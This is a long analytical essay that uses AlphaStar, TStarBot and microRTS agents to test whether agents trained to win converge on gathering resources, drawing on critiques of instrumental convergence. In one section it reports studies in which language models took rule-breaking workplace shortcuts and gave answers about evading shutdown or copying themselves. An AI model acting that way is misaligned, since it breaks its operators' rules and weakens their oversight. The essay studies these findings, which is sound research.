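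Gallow's results give less support to instrumental convergence. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices instrumental reasoning makes more likely than chance would. There is a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, keep one's present desires, or lead to more choices later, but Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources. One critic replied online that none of Gallow's models contains an action resembling the ones on Bostrom's list, so the models can't show that gathering resources isn't convergent. That reply is somewhat persuasive for StarCraft II, where a player mines now only to have better moves later. Still, people who hold that gathering is favoured in general have to show that it is.

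Thorstad objects that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown, and that the conjecture about resources comes without an extended argument. Thorstad also argues that counting reward functions can mislead, and imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either offering Dreamland is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent will do.

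StarCraft II has a similar problem, since one can describe victory as a single state or as millions, one for each final arrangement of buildings. Turner and colleagues accept that their counting is a guide for someone with no prior information about the reward. We know AlphaStar's reward, so counting other rewards adds little to a direct estimate of what wins.

Thorstad also stresses that the degree of power-seeking matters. Many people want some money, few rob banks, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An agent that builds a second base is like a person who wants some money, and concluding that agents will disempower people would take much more evidence. The critics' case is therefore compatible with both the weak and the strong prediction in StarCraft II, but they deny that we could learn much about powerful agents elsewhere from either.

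Tarsney also asks whether gaining power must mean taking it from others. In one example, friends order a pizza together and each would give way if anyone asked for different toppings, so each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. StarCraft II's rules make players compete, so studying it can't help show when rivalry arises without such rules.

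### A cleaner test

A better experiment would train many agents in the same game, with the same network and the same amount of practice, but give each a different goal. Each agent would get its reward once, at the end, without a discount. They should learn from scratch, because copying people who were trying to win would carry habits such as constant worker production into every agent. The goals might include these:

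| Goal | Would extra minerals help? |
|---|---|
| Destroy all enemy buildings | Yes, if the game lasts long enough |
| Still own a building at 20:00 | Yes, against an opponent who attacks |
| Hold the centre of the map at 10:00 | Yes |
| See every part of the map by 15:00 | Somewhat |
| Reach the far corner with one worker by 1:00 | No |
| Lose as quickly as possible | No |

If agents with the first four goals made far more workers than agents with the last two, that would show different goals leading to the same means. AlphaStar games can't show this, however many there are. The test should leave out goals that reward mining directly, such as a high score on Blizzard's victory screen.

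A researcher who picks the goals by hand can get nearly any answer, for example by choosing goals that need an army. Drawing them at random from a large list of conditions that a program can check, such as which unit must be where at what time, would be fairer. The result would still depend on the list, as Tarsney's proof implies. It would also depend on the opponent, because any agent under attack needs soldiers, so the researcher should test each goal against both an aggressive and a passive opponent.

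The last two rows are controls, and recent work on language models suggests a stricter kind. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget. In one pair of conditions, the rules permit the shortcut both times, but it is useful in only one. A model that takes the shortcut equally often in both can't be taking it because it helps. The StarCraft equivalent would be a version of the map with normal minerals, but where minerals can't buy anything the goal requires.

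Across all conditions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the view that agents use convergent means mainly when they need them, rather than from a general tendency to seek them. However, the runs tested whether language models would break workplace rules, so the result may not carry over to mining in StarCraft II, which breaks no rule.

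The test should also follow the agents through training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, on 76 prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown or running copies of itself. A judge model marked 25% of the answers as instrumental after supervised training, 46% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning and 12% at the end. The absolute figures are rough, since a second judge model agreed with the first on only about 69% of answers. Counting workers in StarCraft II needs no judge model, but counting them only in the final agent could miss a similar rise and fall.

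## How did AlphaStar move from rushes to economic play?

DeepMind reported that early in training, AlphaStar agents rushed, while later agents built extra workers and raided the enemy's. This description takes up a few sentences of a blog post and applies to only one of two programs called AlphaStar. DeepMind showed one in January 2019 and published the other that October, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

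| | January 2019 version | October 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four in its online games |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Reward | Game result, with bonuses for some agents | Game result, plus rewards for following human strategies |
| View of the map | Every visible unit at once | Through a camera |
| Opponents | The professionals TLO and MaNa | Anonymous players online |
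| Released games | 11 replays | All its online games |

The October league started afresh from agents that had only imitated people, so it did not inherit the strategies of the January agents.

### One reward at the end of the game

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave the October version a sparse, undiscounted reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The agent therefore had to learn from a very large number of finished games whether buying a Probe in the first minute makes a win more likely.

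AlphaStar learned economic play using a value function, a part of the network that predicts the result from the current position. If games go better than predicted after the agent orders a Nexus, training makes that order more likely in similar positions. During training, the value function also receives information about the opponent's units that the agent doesn't have. In one test, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games against a fixed group of opponents, while agents trained without it won 22%. The information probably matters a good deal for judging investments, since a Nexus is a good purchase against an opponent making workers but a bad one against an opponent making Zealots.

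Building workers also helps only if the agent later spends the extra resources well, which is why random play undervalues them. Vinyals and colleagues reduced this problem with an update rule called UPGO. When a later action looks worse than average, UPGO uses the value function's prediction in place of the rest of the game, so a later mistake does not count against a good early decision. Adding UPGO raised the win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%. The researchers did not measure whether it also made agents build more workers.

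The rewards in January were less uniform. Most agents learned from wins and losses without a discount, but DeepMind also gave some of them "internal motivations" to make the league more varied. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, told players in an online question session that one agent earned 1 for a win, or 2 if it had also built at least one Disruptor, an advanced Protoss unit. DeepMind's post doesn't list all of these bonuses, so one of them could have favoured workers or bases.

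### How the league chooses opponents

An agent rewarded only for winning learns whatever beats the opponents it meets, so its strategy depends on them. In the October league, twelve agents were learning at any time. The league regularly saved copies of them that stopped learning but remained available as opponents. By the end, it contained almost 900 players.

A learning agent A meets a frozen player B with probability

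P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

Here x_B is the chance that A beats B, and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The usual choice of f is (1 − x)^p, which gives the most games to the opponents A is least likely to beat and none to an opponent that A always beats. Silver described the January version similarly, saying that agents met old competitors in proportion to how often those competitors beat them, which is the case p = 1.

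Suppose an agent beats an old rusher 95% of the time, an old economic player 70% of the time and a recent copy of itself 50% of the time. With p = 1, the three get weights of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.50, so the rusher appears in about 6% of the agent's games. Now suppose the agent starts to neglect early defence and beats the rusher only 60% of the time. The rusher's weight rises to 0.40 and its share of games to 33%, so the agent gets much more practice against rushes.

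Vinyals and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, which differ mainly in whom they play.

The main agents, one for each race, are the ones that later played people. They play 35% of their training games against the current main agents and 50% against opponents chosen by the formula from all past players. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.

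Main exploiters, also one per race, play against the main agents to find their weaknesses. If an exploiter wins less than 20% of these games, it plays some of its games against older, easier copies of the main agents instead. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the network it started from, which imitates people.

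League exploiters, two per race, play against all past players to find strategies that beat the whole league. Each time a copy of an exploiter is saved, the exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset.

In a simplified experiment with one map and only Protoss, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised this to 1,824.

All three kinds of agent get the same reward for winning, but in very different situations. A main exploiter starts from human-like play and has limited time to beat a few known opponents. Rushing is an obvious way to do that, and Vinyals and colleagues note that exploiters may quickly find specialist strategies that a prepared opponent could beat. They don't list those strategies, so it is unclear how many were rushes. If many were, rushing could have survived in the league long after the main agents gave it up,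 and agents trained to win would include some that rushed and some that didn't.

### From cannons to extra workers

AlphaStar used early attacks before the January league. In November 2018, at Blizzard's convention BlizzCon, Vinyals and colleagues described an early agent that attacked with its workers as soon as the game began and beat Blizzard's built-in "Insane" opponent half the time. After DeepMind trained the agent on human replays, it built up its economy in the standard way and defended against cannon rushes. It learned this economic play by copying people, before any league existed.

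The January league also began with agents that had imitated people. According to DeepMind, agents early in the league nevertheless favoured "cheesy" strategies, such as very quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templar, Protoss soldiers that are invisible to opponents without a unit or building that can detect them. As training continued, agents abandoned these strategies. Later agents gained economic strength by "over-extending a base with more workers" (oversaturation), or sacrificed two Oracles, which are fast flying units, to disrupt the opponent's workers. DeepMind compared this change to the way human players had discovered new strategies since StarCraft's release.

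DeepMind measured which agents belonged to the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit, but its post has no figures for how often agents rushed on a given day, when they attacked or how many workers they had. Agents could keep using a strategy after it had dropped out of that mixture. The distribution gave the newest agents the most weight, so the strongest late agents evidently beat the earlier ones. This fits DeepMind's account, but it would fit equally well if the later agents had become better at attacking.

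### Why a rush stops winning

A rush is easier to learn than a long game. The attacker needs to get only a short series of actions right, whereas an economic player must train workers, expand, defend, choose an army and use it well, and a mistake at any stage can lose the game. DeepMind made the related point in October 2019 that some strategies are easier to improve than others, and that plain reinforcement learning would focus on those and abandon the rest before learning to play them properly.

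Opponents that have never faced a rush are bad at stopping one. If a cannon rush wins unless it is stopped, a stopped rush always loses, and equal players each win half of their normal games, then rushing is the better choice as long as opponents stop fewer than half of the rushes. The rusher wins 70% of its games when opponents stop 30% of its rushes, but only 20% when they stop 80%.

The league's matchmaking trains agents to defend against rushes. It favours hard opponents, so if a rusher wins 70% of its games, the other agents meet it more often and get more practice at defending. Some defences are simple, such as using a few workers to kill a Probe or an unfinished cannon, or building one Observer to reveal Dark Templar. Agents meet the rusher less often once its rush starts to fail, but frozen copies of it stay in the league, and an agent that drops its defences soon faces them again.

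Failed rushes also make investment more attractive. When most games last beyond the first attack, the decisive fight comes later and more purchases have time to pay off. In the payback model, an early second Nexus is a handicap in a fight at 3:00 but an advantage in one at 5:00. Agents can make this shift without any general preference for resources, as long as their opponents survive the opening.

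The Dark Templar rushes may also have faded because the agents became better at detecting invisible units. The January agents received the game's data directly, as a list of units, instead of looking at a screen (Irpan, 2019). A human has to notice the faint shimmer of an invisible unit, but AlphaStar began building Observers as soon as MaNa's Dark Templar came into range. Vinyals told players that early agents received no information about the shimmer and that DeepMind added it later. If DeepMind added it during the league, which Vinyals didn't specify, hidden attacks would have become weaker for a reason unrelated to economics.

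The October results contain better evidence that agents learned to defend. Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 test opponents to follow particular human strategies, including a cannon rush and early flying units, and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on. The main exploiters did worse over time, so weaknesses in the main agents became harder to find. Both results suggest that unusual attacks stopped working, but neither shows how the main agents spent the minerals they no longer had to risk.

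### A chart without workers

A chart in the October paper shows the average number of each unit type the Protoss agents built over the 44 days, with separate panels for main agents and exploiters. The exploiters moved rapidly between different armies, while the main agents changed more gradually. Vinyals and colleagues took these changes as a sign of "diverse strategic progression".

According to the caption, "Worker units are removed for clarity." This is reasonable in a chart about armies, since agents make so many workers that they could obscure the other units, but workers are the investment that matters most here. An agent that made 20 Probes could look identical in the chart to one that made 60.

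Restoring the workers would not fully solve the problem, because the chart also divides every number by that of the most common unit. An agent that builds 20 Stalkers and 10 Zealots looks the same as one that builds 40 and 20, although the second needed a much larger income. The chart also doesn't show when the agents built their units, so readers can't tell Stalkers built for an attack at 4:00 from Stalkers built for a fight at 12:00. If it includes only units, as the caption suggests, it also leaves out new bases and the Photon Cannons of a cannon rush.

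A more useful chart would plot worker and army supply against game time for agents from each week of training, showing directly whether later agents invested more in their economies. DeepMind already had the data, because AlphaStar's input included both figures at every step.

### What players saw in the replays

The released games can partly fill the gap, because anyone can open a replay and count workers. The October files contain every game AlphaStar played online, including 90 by the final version, 30 for each race. The professionals' comments that DeepMind published with them discuss fighting, style and fairness, but not how the agent ran its economy. Most of the detailed discussion is about the 11 games from January.

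Irpan saw an agent that attacked early but never stopped building workers, even when this delayed its first expansion. It built many Stalkers, an early unit that shoots from a distance, and used them to wear the enemy down until it could win with an all-out attack. Irpan thought AlphaStar was trying to win before the opponent had enough Immortals, a later unit that normally beats Stalkers.

MaNa's account explains how AlphaStar combined early aggression with economic play. He said human attackers usually stake their whole plan on an attack, but AlphaStar never fully committed and always had an economy ready to continue the game. When he saw many Gateways and little advanced technology, he expected to lose within a minute, so he spent too much on defence and managed his own economy badly. The threat of an all-out rush therefore weakened his economy, while AlphaStar avoided the damage that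 rushing usually does to the attacker's own.

One viewer who studied MaNa's fourth game found that AlphaStar stopped making workers when it had 48 on two bases, with 17 and 19 on minerals and the rest presumably on gas. Those 36 mineral workers were only four more than the efficient number for two bases. AlphaStar trained no workers for almost two minutes, added a 49th when its third base finished, and then made no more. Vinyals called the analysis interesting and said it was very hard to know why AlphaStar acted as it did. The pause fits the payback rule, under which a player should stop buying workers shortly before a decisive fight, but one game isn't enough evidence that AlphaStar had learned it.

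Rushing had not disappeared by the end of the 14 days. Viewers of MaNa's fifth game described a proxy attack, in which AlphaStar put production buildings close to his base, including a Stargate, which makes flying units. AlphaStar won the game. DeepMind's statement that the league discarded risky rushes is therefore best read as referring to cannon and Dark Templar rushes, since some of the agents it chose for the match still opened with hidden aggression.

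AlphaStar's fighting skill makes all of these games harder to interpret. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, measured each side's actions per minute in battle, averaged over five seconds. Professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350, and none clearly exceeded 450. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concluded that it probably won through speed, though the question was harder to settle than many critics thought.

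In the payback model, better control lets an agent win with a smaller army, which makes early attacks more attractive and large investments less necessary. The mixture of Stalker attacks and extra workers may therefore suit a very fast player better than a human one. DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar's actions for the October version, and TLO, by then a co-author of the paper, said that its control no longer felt superhuman. Removing the limits altogether made agents weaker in tests. Vinyals and colleagues suggest this was possibly because the agents spent more effort refining their fighting than learning varied strategies.

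### Does oversaturation help?

*AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the site of *Team Liquid*, the professional team that TLO and MaNa played for, listed oversaturated mineral fields among the choices that professionals would question. Fans in the thread below it disagreed about this. One wondered whether the extra Probes were a discovery that challenged what people know about the game. Another was sad that the AI couldn't manage its workers better, since this is one of the first things a beginner learns.

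Extra Probes at an oversaturated base pay back slowly and would earn the full rate at a second base, but they help protect income against raids. Suppose one player has 16 workers on minerals and another has 22, and each loses six to a raid. The first player's income drops from about 940 minerals a minute to 590, while the second player's drops from about 1,190 to 940. The six extra Probes cost 300 minerals, which 16 workers mine in about 20 seconds.

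Extra workers can replace those lost to raids, so their value depends on how often raids come and how much damage they do. AlphaStar practised against agents that controlled Oracles very well and would sacrifice them to kill workers. Building extra workers could therefore make sense against those agents but be wasteful against most people.

MaNa produced Probes constantly in the live exhibition match in January, which he won against a new AlphaStar agent with a camera, and said this had worked out well. He hoped it would be the first thing he learned from AlphaStar, but he had tried it in only a few games against people, none against very good Protoss players, and a recent patch had changed how players scout. Irpan thought the idea was not unreasonable, but that it was too early to say whether people should copy it.

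Professionals mostly didn't adopt oversaturation, AlphaStar's habit of making extra workers. At the end of 2020, a commentator who followed the GSL, South Korea's leading StarCraft II league, wrote that players had completed 1,003 games there since AlphaStar's demonstration. The commentator knew of none in which a player had made extra workers as protection against raids. Players who did make extra workers had other reasons, such as preparing to move them to a new base or being trapped in their own. This is one person's tally, and professionals can be slow to change their habits, but they had almost two years and a strong incentive to adopt anything that won games. Oversaturation was probably a response to AlphaStar's opponents and not a general improvement in how to play.

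### Which prediction does the record support?

Every account of the January games supports the weak prediction that an agent trained to win will invest in growth. AlphaStar trained workers, expanded and kept its economy running while it attacked. The game's prices alone would lead us to expect this, as would AlphaStar's training on human games.

The strong prediction, that such an agent will put growth before attack in most games, remains open. DeepMind's account is some evidence for it, but the Stalker attacks and the proxy Stargate are evidence against it. The proposed test, which depends on when the second base is finished, also handles oversaturation badly. An agent that fills one base with 22 workers, attacks and only then expands fails the test, even though it has invested heavily in its economy. A better test would compare the minerals spent on workers and bases before the first decisive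 attack with those spent on the army.

Worker raids should be counted separately from rushes and economic growth. Two Oracles cost 300 minerals and 300 gas. If gas is valued the same as minerals and the defender replaces Probes from one Nexus, the resulting losses, including missed mining, match that cost after about seven kills, so the raid breaks even if both Oracles die. A raid lowers the defender's income rather than raising the attacker's, but either change helps the attacker equally when the two are racing to build a bigger army. Counting raids as rushes would overstate AlphaStar's early aggression, while counting them as growth would overstate its economy.

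The 90 final games from October would be enough to distinguish an agent that puts economic growth first 65% of the time from one that does so half the time. They would show how the agent plays against humans, whose openings affect when it has to fight.

AlphaStar's third base in its fourth game against MaNa is the most suggestive case for the surplus prediction, that an agent will gather more than it needs to win. Spreading the existing mineral workers over three bases instead of two would raise income by only about 40 minerals a minute, so AlphaStar would need about ten minutes to recover the 400 minerals spent on the Nexus. But a base's smaller mineral patches run out early, so AlphaStar may have been replacing income it was about to lose rather than gathering a surplus.

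## How much of the economic play was copied from people?

DeepMind first taught AlphaStar to copy people, so it could already train workers and expand before reinforcement learning began. Some of its economic play is therefore evidence about how people play StarCraft, and only weak evidence about what an agent learns from winning.

### How human games shaped AlphaStar

For the October 2019 version of AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues collected 971,000 replays of online games by players in roughly the top 22%. They trained a network to predict each player's next action from what that player had seen so far, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, close to the rating the finished agent later reached. Without any reinforcement learning, this imitation agent ranked above 84% of players on Blizzard's online service. Reaching that rank requires making workers and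 opening new bases, so AlphaStar did both from the start. The human openings it learned from also carried information about winning, because players had spent years working out which ones win.

Human games also gave the agents a target during reinforcement learning. Vinyals and colleagues summarised a human game in a statistic called z, which contains the build order (the first 20 units and buildings the player made) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game. The main agents often received the z of a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for matching it. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's). Each type of extra reward was active 25% of the time.

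If z comes from a game with an early second Nexus, the agent earns reward for building that Nexus even if it loses. If the build order includes Probes, its 20 items cover about the first two minutes of a Protoss game, long enough for a second Nexus but not a third. The other part of z probably does little to encourage expansion, because it appears to record which kinds of things a player had, not how many. One Nexus and 20 Probes would therefore match four Nexuses and 70 Probes.

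z can also carry a rush. Vinyals and colleagues made their cannon-rush test opponent by fixing z to that strategy. So the extra reward pushed agents towards whatever people had done, and most people expand sooner or later. When the finished agents played online, they received no z and chose their own strategies.

Finally, Vinyals and colleagues penalised an agent throughout training for drifting away from the imitation agent. They measured the drift by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

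D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two agents give to action a. If the imitation agent trains a Probe 90% of the time in some position, an agent that does so 80% of the time has a divergence of about 0.04, while one that does so 10% of the time has a divergence of about 1.76, about forty times as much. The penalty therefore allows small adjustments to a human habit but strongly discourages dropping one, so an agent might never give up worker production even if doing so would let it win slightly more often.

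The January agents probably didn't copy their oversaturation from people, since professionals would have questioned it. They must have picked it up during reinforcement learning, either because it won games or because of one of DeepMind's bonuses.

### What the ablation measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested the role of the human data with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. They used the same one-map Protoss setup as in their exploiter tests, but without exploiters. On the scale they used, a bot that never acts scores 0.

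| Human data used | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

Human data evidently helped much more as a continuing influence than as a starting point. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitation agent when nothing held it near human play. The penalty for straying from human play added another 380, and z another 140.

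These ratings measure strength, and the paper doesn't report how many workers or bases any of the five agents built. The agent without human data scored 149, which is too low to suggest that it would rush. Blizzard's Very Easy bot, which avoids building large armies, scores 418 on the same scale, and a competent rush should beat it. The agent without human data had probably not found any workable plan, so its rating doesn't show which plan it would have preferred.

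The agents in this test also trained for a fairly short time, at most 10 billion steps each. At the speed that Tencent researchers later estimated for AlphaStar's main agents, that is about two and a half days of the full 44-day run. An agent without human data might have improved more with longer training, though it had a long way to go.

To test directly whether expansion is copied from people, researchers could train an agent to imitate only games in which the player stayed on one base, then see whether it starts building a second during reinforcement learning. If it did, it could not have learned to expand from the replays.

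### Agents with little or no human data

Several smaller projects come closer to that test. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues published baselines for StarCraft II, which are simple first attempts for later work to beat. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes TStarBot1, a Zerg agent trained at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Opanowicz's bachelor's thesis at the University of Wrocław, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), describes Protoss agents trained on a single PC. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) uses microRTS, a small strategy game for AI research in which players harvest resources, put up buildings and fight on a grid.

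| Agent | Human games | Reward | Opponents | Economic play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 baselines, rewarded for the result | None | Win, tie or loss | Easiest built-in bot | No viable strategy |
| 2017 baselines, rewarded for score | None | Change in Blizzard's score | Easiest built-in bot | Most kept only their first workers mining |
| TStarBot1 | None | Win, tie or loss | Built-in bots at six levels | Three or four bases, but a preference for rushing |
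| Opanowicz, without the KL penalty | About 18,000 | Result, plus small amounts for mining and destruction | Easy Zerg bot | Zealot rush |
| Opanowicz, with the KL penalty | About 18,000 | The same | Easy and Medium bots | Many workers and bases |
| Huang and colleagues, microRTS | None | Result, plus harvesting, workers, buildings, attacks and soldiers | Four scripted bots | Two harvesting workers, a rush, then soldiers |

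None of the 2017 baselines won a game. The best agent trained with the win-or-loss reward learned to avoid losing by using a Terran ability to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of range. Games ended in a tie after 30 minutes, so it received a reward of 0 instead of −1. It had almost no economy or army.

Most of the agents rewarded for Blizzard's score built no workers, which is more surprising. The score counts a unit at what it cost, so buying a worker leaves the score unchanged at first and raises it once the worker mines.

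Vinyals and colleagues saw much the same thing in a mini-game with no enemy, which rewarded agents for the total resources they collected in a fixed time. Only their best convolutional agent (convolutional networks are designed for image-like input) learned to make more workers, even though gathering was every agent's whole goal and more workers were the obvious way to gather more. That agent averaged 3,978, while the other two network designs averaged about 3,350, a novice human 6,880 and a Grandmaster player 7,566. The other agents' failure to make more workers fits Bostrom's view that instrumental convergence predicts less about less capable agents.

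TStarBot1 is the best evidence that an agent can learn to expand without copying anyone. It trained without replays, its only reward was the result of the game, and it tended to build three or four bases. It beat the built-in bots at levels 1 to 9 in at least 90% of games, and the level 10 bot, which cheats by getting extra resources, in 81%. Sun and colleagues show one game in which it attacked as early as it could and another in which it built a strong army first.

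But people helped TStarBot1 in a different way. Sun and colleagues wrote 165 high-level actions for it, such as "BuildHatchery", and hand-written rules chose which Drone would build and where. For this experiment they cut the 100 attack actions to three, which left 68 actions. Building a new base was therefore a single choice among 68, and the agent chose an action only about every two seconds. Its economic preferences weren't copied from people, but these actions and rules made economic play very easy to try.

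TStarBot1 also didn't keep to economic play. It beat TStarBot2, a related program that follows hand-written rules, every time, usually with a Zergling rush that TStarBot2 could not counter. Against people it won two games and lost nine, and it lost consistently once a player learned that it favored that rush. Sun and colleagues blamed a narrow range of opponents and exploration too shallow to discover advanced units.

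Other projects got their high-level actions from people more directly. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* extracts them from experts' games, reducing the number of choices by a factor of ten, and trains the agent against opponents of increasing difficulty. Human habits can influence the agent's play even if it never imitates a whole game, because the extracted actions don't include sequences that experts never used.

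Opanowicz's agents started by imitating about 18,000 human games, and they show how a copied economy can change in later training. One agent without a KL penalty built several Gateways, made about ten Zealots and sent them in waves as fast as it could, even though Opanowicz kept training it on human replays during reinforcement learning. Two other agents with the penalty built many workers and bases as well as many Gateways.

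Opanowicz suspected that the missing penalty explained the unusual strategy. That is plausible and consistent with the penalty being worth 380 points to AlphaStar. But the rushing agent also trained only against the Easy Zerg bot, while the others faced a mix of Easy and Medium bots, and its discount factor gave it a horizon one-fifth as long. Any of these differences could encourage rushing, and Opanowicz changed them all at once. The reward for mining is unlikely to have mattered much in either case, because 10,000 minerals earned only a tenth as much as a win.

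The rush was a reasonable choice at this level of skill. Against the Hard bot, which none of the agents had met in training, the rushing agent won 44 of 300 games, while the two expanding agents won 28 and 12. The expanding agents won more games against the Medium bot, 168 and 192 to the rushing agent's 151, but they had practised against it.

In microRTS, Huang and colleagues' best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 bots, most of them from past competitions. Against the 2020 champion it usually harvested with two workers, destroyed the enemy base with a rush of other workers, and then built barracks and soldiers. Workers can fight usefully in microRTS, so making more of them serves both expansion and aggression, and the game is poorly suited to studying the two separately.

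The reward also influenced which strategy the agents learned. It gave 10 points for a win, 1 for each resource harvested, 1 for each worker, 1 for each attack and 4 for each soldier. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 500 steps away was worth about 0.07, much less than harvesting one resource now. One network design earned far more of this reward than another by building more barracks and soldiers and harvesting with three workers, but it won about as often. The reward directly encouraged the extra harvesting, which an observer unaware of this might mistake for a surplus that supports the surplus prediction.

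### Why exploration favours short plans

A reinforcement-learning agent can only strengthen behaviour it has already tried. At first it acts more or less at random, so it finds short plans well before long ones.

As an invented example, suppose a rush needs six correct decisions, an economic win needs twenty, and a beginner agent gets each one right half the time. The agent will pull off the rush by luck about once in 64 games and the economic win about once in a million. It will therefore see more than 16,000 successful rushes for each economic win, and training will make the rush more likely after every one of them. The agent would learn to rush even if the economic plan could win far more often once mastered.

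Carrying out only part of a long plan is also often worse than not starting it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few flying units and uses them badly, it loses more often, and training moves it back to ground units. The same can happen when an agent builds a second Nexus without adding Probes or defending it.

The 2017 agent that flew its buildings away had found a very short plan for avoiding defeat, and DeepMind's early agent that attacked with its workers at the start of every game had found one of the shortest possible plans for winning. Both played against a built-in bot that couldn't counter the trick, so neither had to find another plan.

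Even an attack can take many steps if each action is small. In microRTS, an agent moves each unit one square at a time, and *Action Guidance* (2020) notes that an untrained agent is unlikely to move a unit far enough in the right direction to attack anything by chance. The version of AlphaStar trained without human data had a similar problem on a much larger scale, with around 10^26 possible choices at each step. This is probably why it didn't even learn to rush well.

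Researchers have several ways around the exploration problem, and each can tilt the choice between economy and attack. High-level actions such as TStarBot1's shorten long plans. Shaped rewards give the agent credit for intermediate steps, and *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) still describes them as often necessary to get learning started in microRTS. But the designer chooses which steps to reward. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023), another microRTS project, gives one point each for harvesting, making a worker and attacking, which is in effect a guess that the three are equally useful. Human games solve the exploration problem most completely, because the agent starts with the long plan already in place, but they also make it hardest to know what the agent would have found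 for itself.

Early rushing in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that rushing is the best way to win, because it may only be the easiest way to start winning. The evidence is much better if the agent still rushes after long training against opponents that can defend.

### Successors that started from replays

The groups that came closest to AlphaStar's results also started with human games. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a Terran agent on 105,034 replays and then in a league. The agent won all its test matches against people, including two 2–0 victories over top professionals. Wang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning could hardly have discovered the range of human strategies from scratch.

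Copying also took surprisingly little data. An agent that imitated only 4,638 replays did about as well as one that imitated all 105,034. At their best, both won slightly over 70% of games against the built-in Elite bot, and larger training batches and extra training on strong players' wins later raised this to 97%. TStarBot1, which learned by trial and error, needed about 1.6 million games to win 75% against the bot one level below. It played a different race from the imitation agents, so the comparison is rough, but a few thousand human games can replace a great deal of trial and error.

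Tencent's next agent, TStarBot-X, shows how far such an agent moves away from the human play it learned from. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained it on 309,571 Zerg games. Their main agent, like AlphaStar's, earned a reward for following z 25% of the time, and the reward for winning had no discount. The penalty for drifting from human play applied only in the first four minutes of each game, when players make most of their early economic decisions.

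TStarBot-X's build orders still moved steadily away from the human ones. When Han and colleagues kept the z rewards on throughout two days of training, the build orders stayed close to the human ones, but the agent improved much more slowly. Its best way to win more games was evidently to depart from human openings. Han and colleagues measured how far the build orders moved but not in which direction, so TStarBot-X may have been making more workers than people do, or fewer.

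Some of the rushes in the TStarBot-X league came from human data, as did economic play. Han and colleagues found that when they ran a copy of AlphaStar's league on their much smaller budget, its agents settled on a few kinds of unit. To get more variety, they prepared six imitation agents, each trained further on games that featured one unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for exploiters. One was trained on worker rushes, and another on a fast attack with Roaches, an early Zerg soldier.

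AlphaStar probably copied most of its opening economy. The imitation agent could not have played as well as it did without one, and the penalty discouraged later training from abandoning it. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning added. The released games include 90 by the imitation agent, so a researcher could estimate this by comparing its workers and bases at the five-minute mark with the final agent's. The final agent faced stronger opponents, which would account for some of any difference, but if there were no difference, its early economy would look almost entirely copied from people.

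## Does the right balance depend on the opponent?

AlphaStar copied openings that people had developed by playing one another, and an opening that beats one kind of opponent can lose to another. Assigning win rates to the matchups between greedy, safe and rushing openings shows how a player who cares only about winning should choose.

### The perfect mix of three openings

In this invented example, each player picks an opening without seeing the other's choice. A rush beats greedy play by 0.30, greedy play beats safe play by 0.15, and safe play beats a rush by 0.20. These edges are average scores when a win counts 1 and a loss −1, so an edge of 0.30 means winning 65% of games.

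A player who always picks the same opening will lose to anyone who notices, so it is better to vary. If the player rushes with probability r, plays greedily with probability g and plays safely with probability s, the opponent can expect these scores:

| Opponent's opening | Opponent's expected score |
|---|---|
| Rush | 0.30g − 0.20s |
| Greedy | 0.15s − 0.30r |
| Safe | 0.20r − 0.15g |

If any of these is above zero, the opponent can profit by choosing that opening every time. The player can prevent this only by making all three zero, which requires s = 2r and g = 4r/3. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the player should rush in 3/13 of games (23%), play greedily in 4/13 (31%) and play safely in 6/13 (46%). This mix is the game's Nash equilibrium, and a player who uses it breaks even against any opponent, even one who knows the mix.

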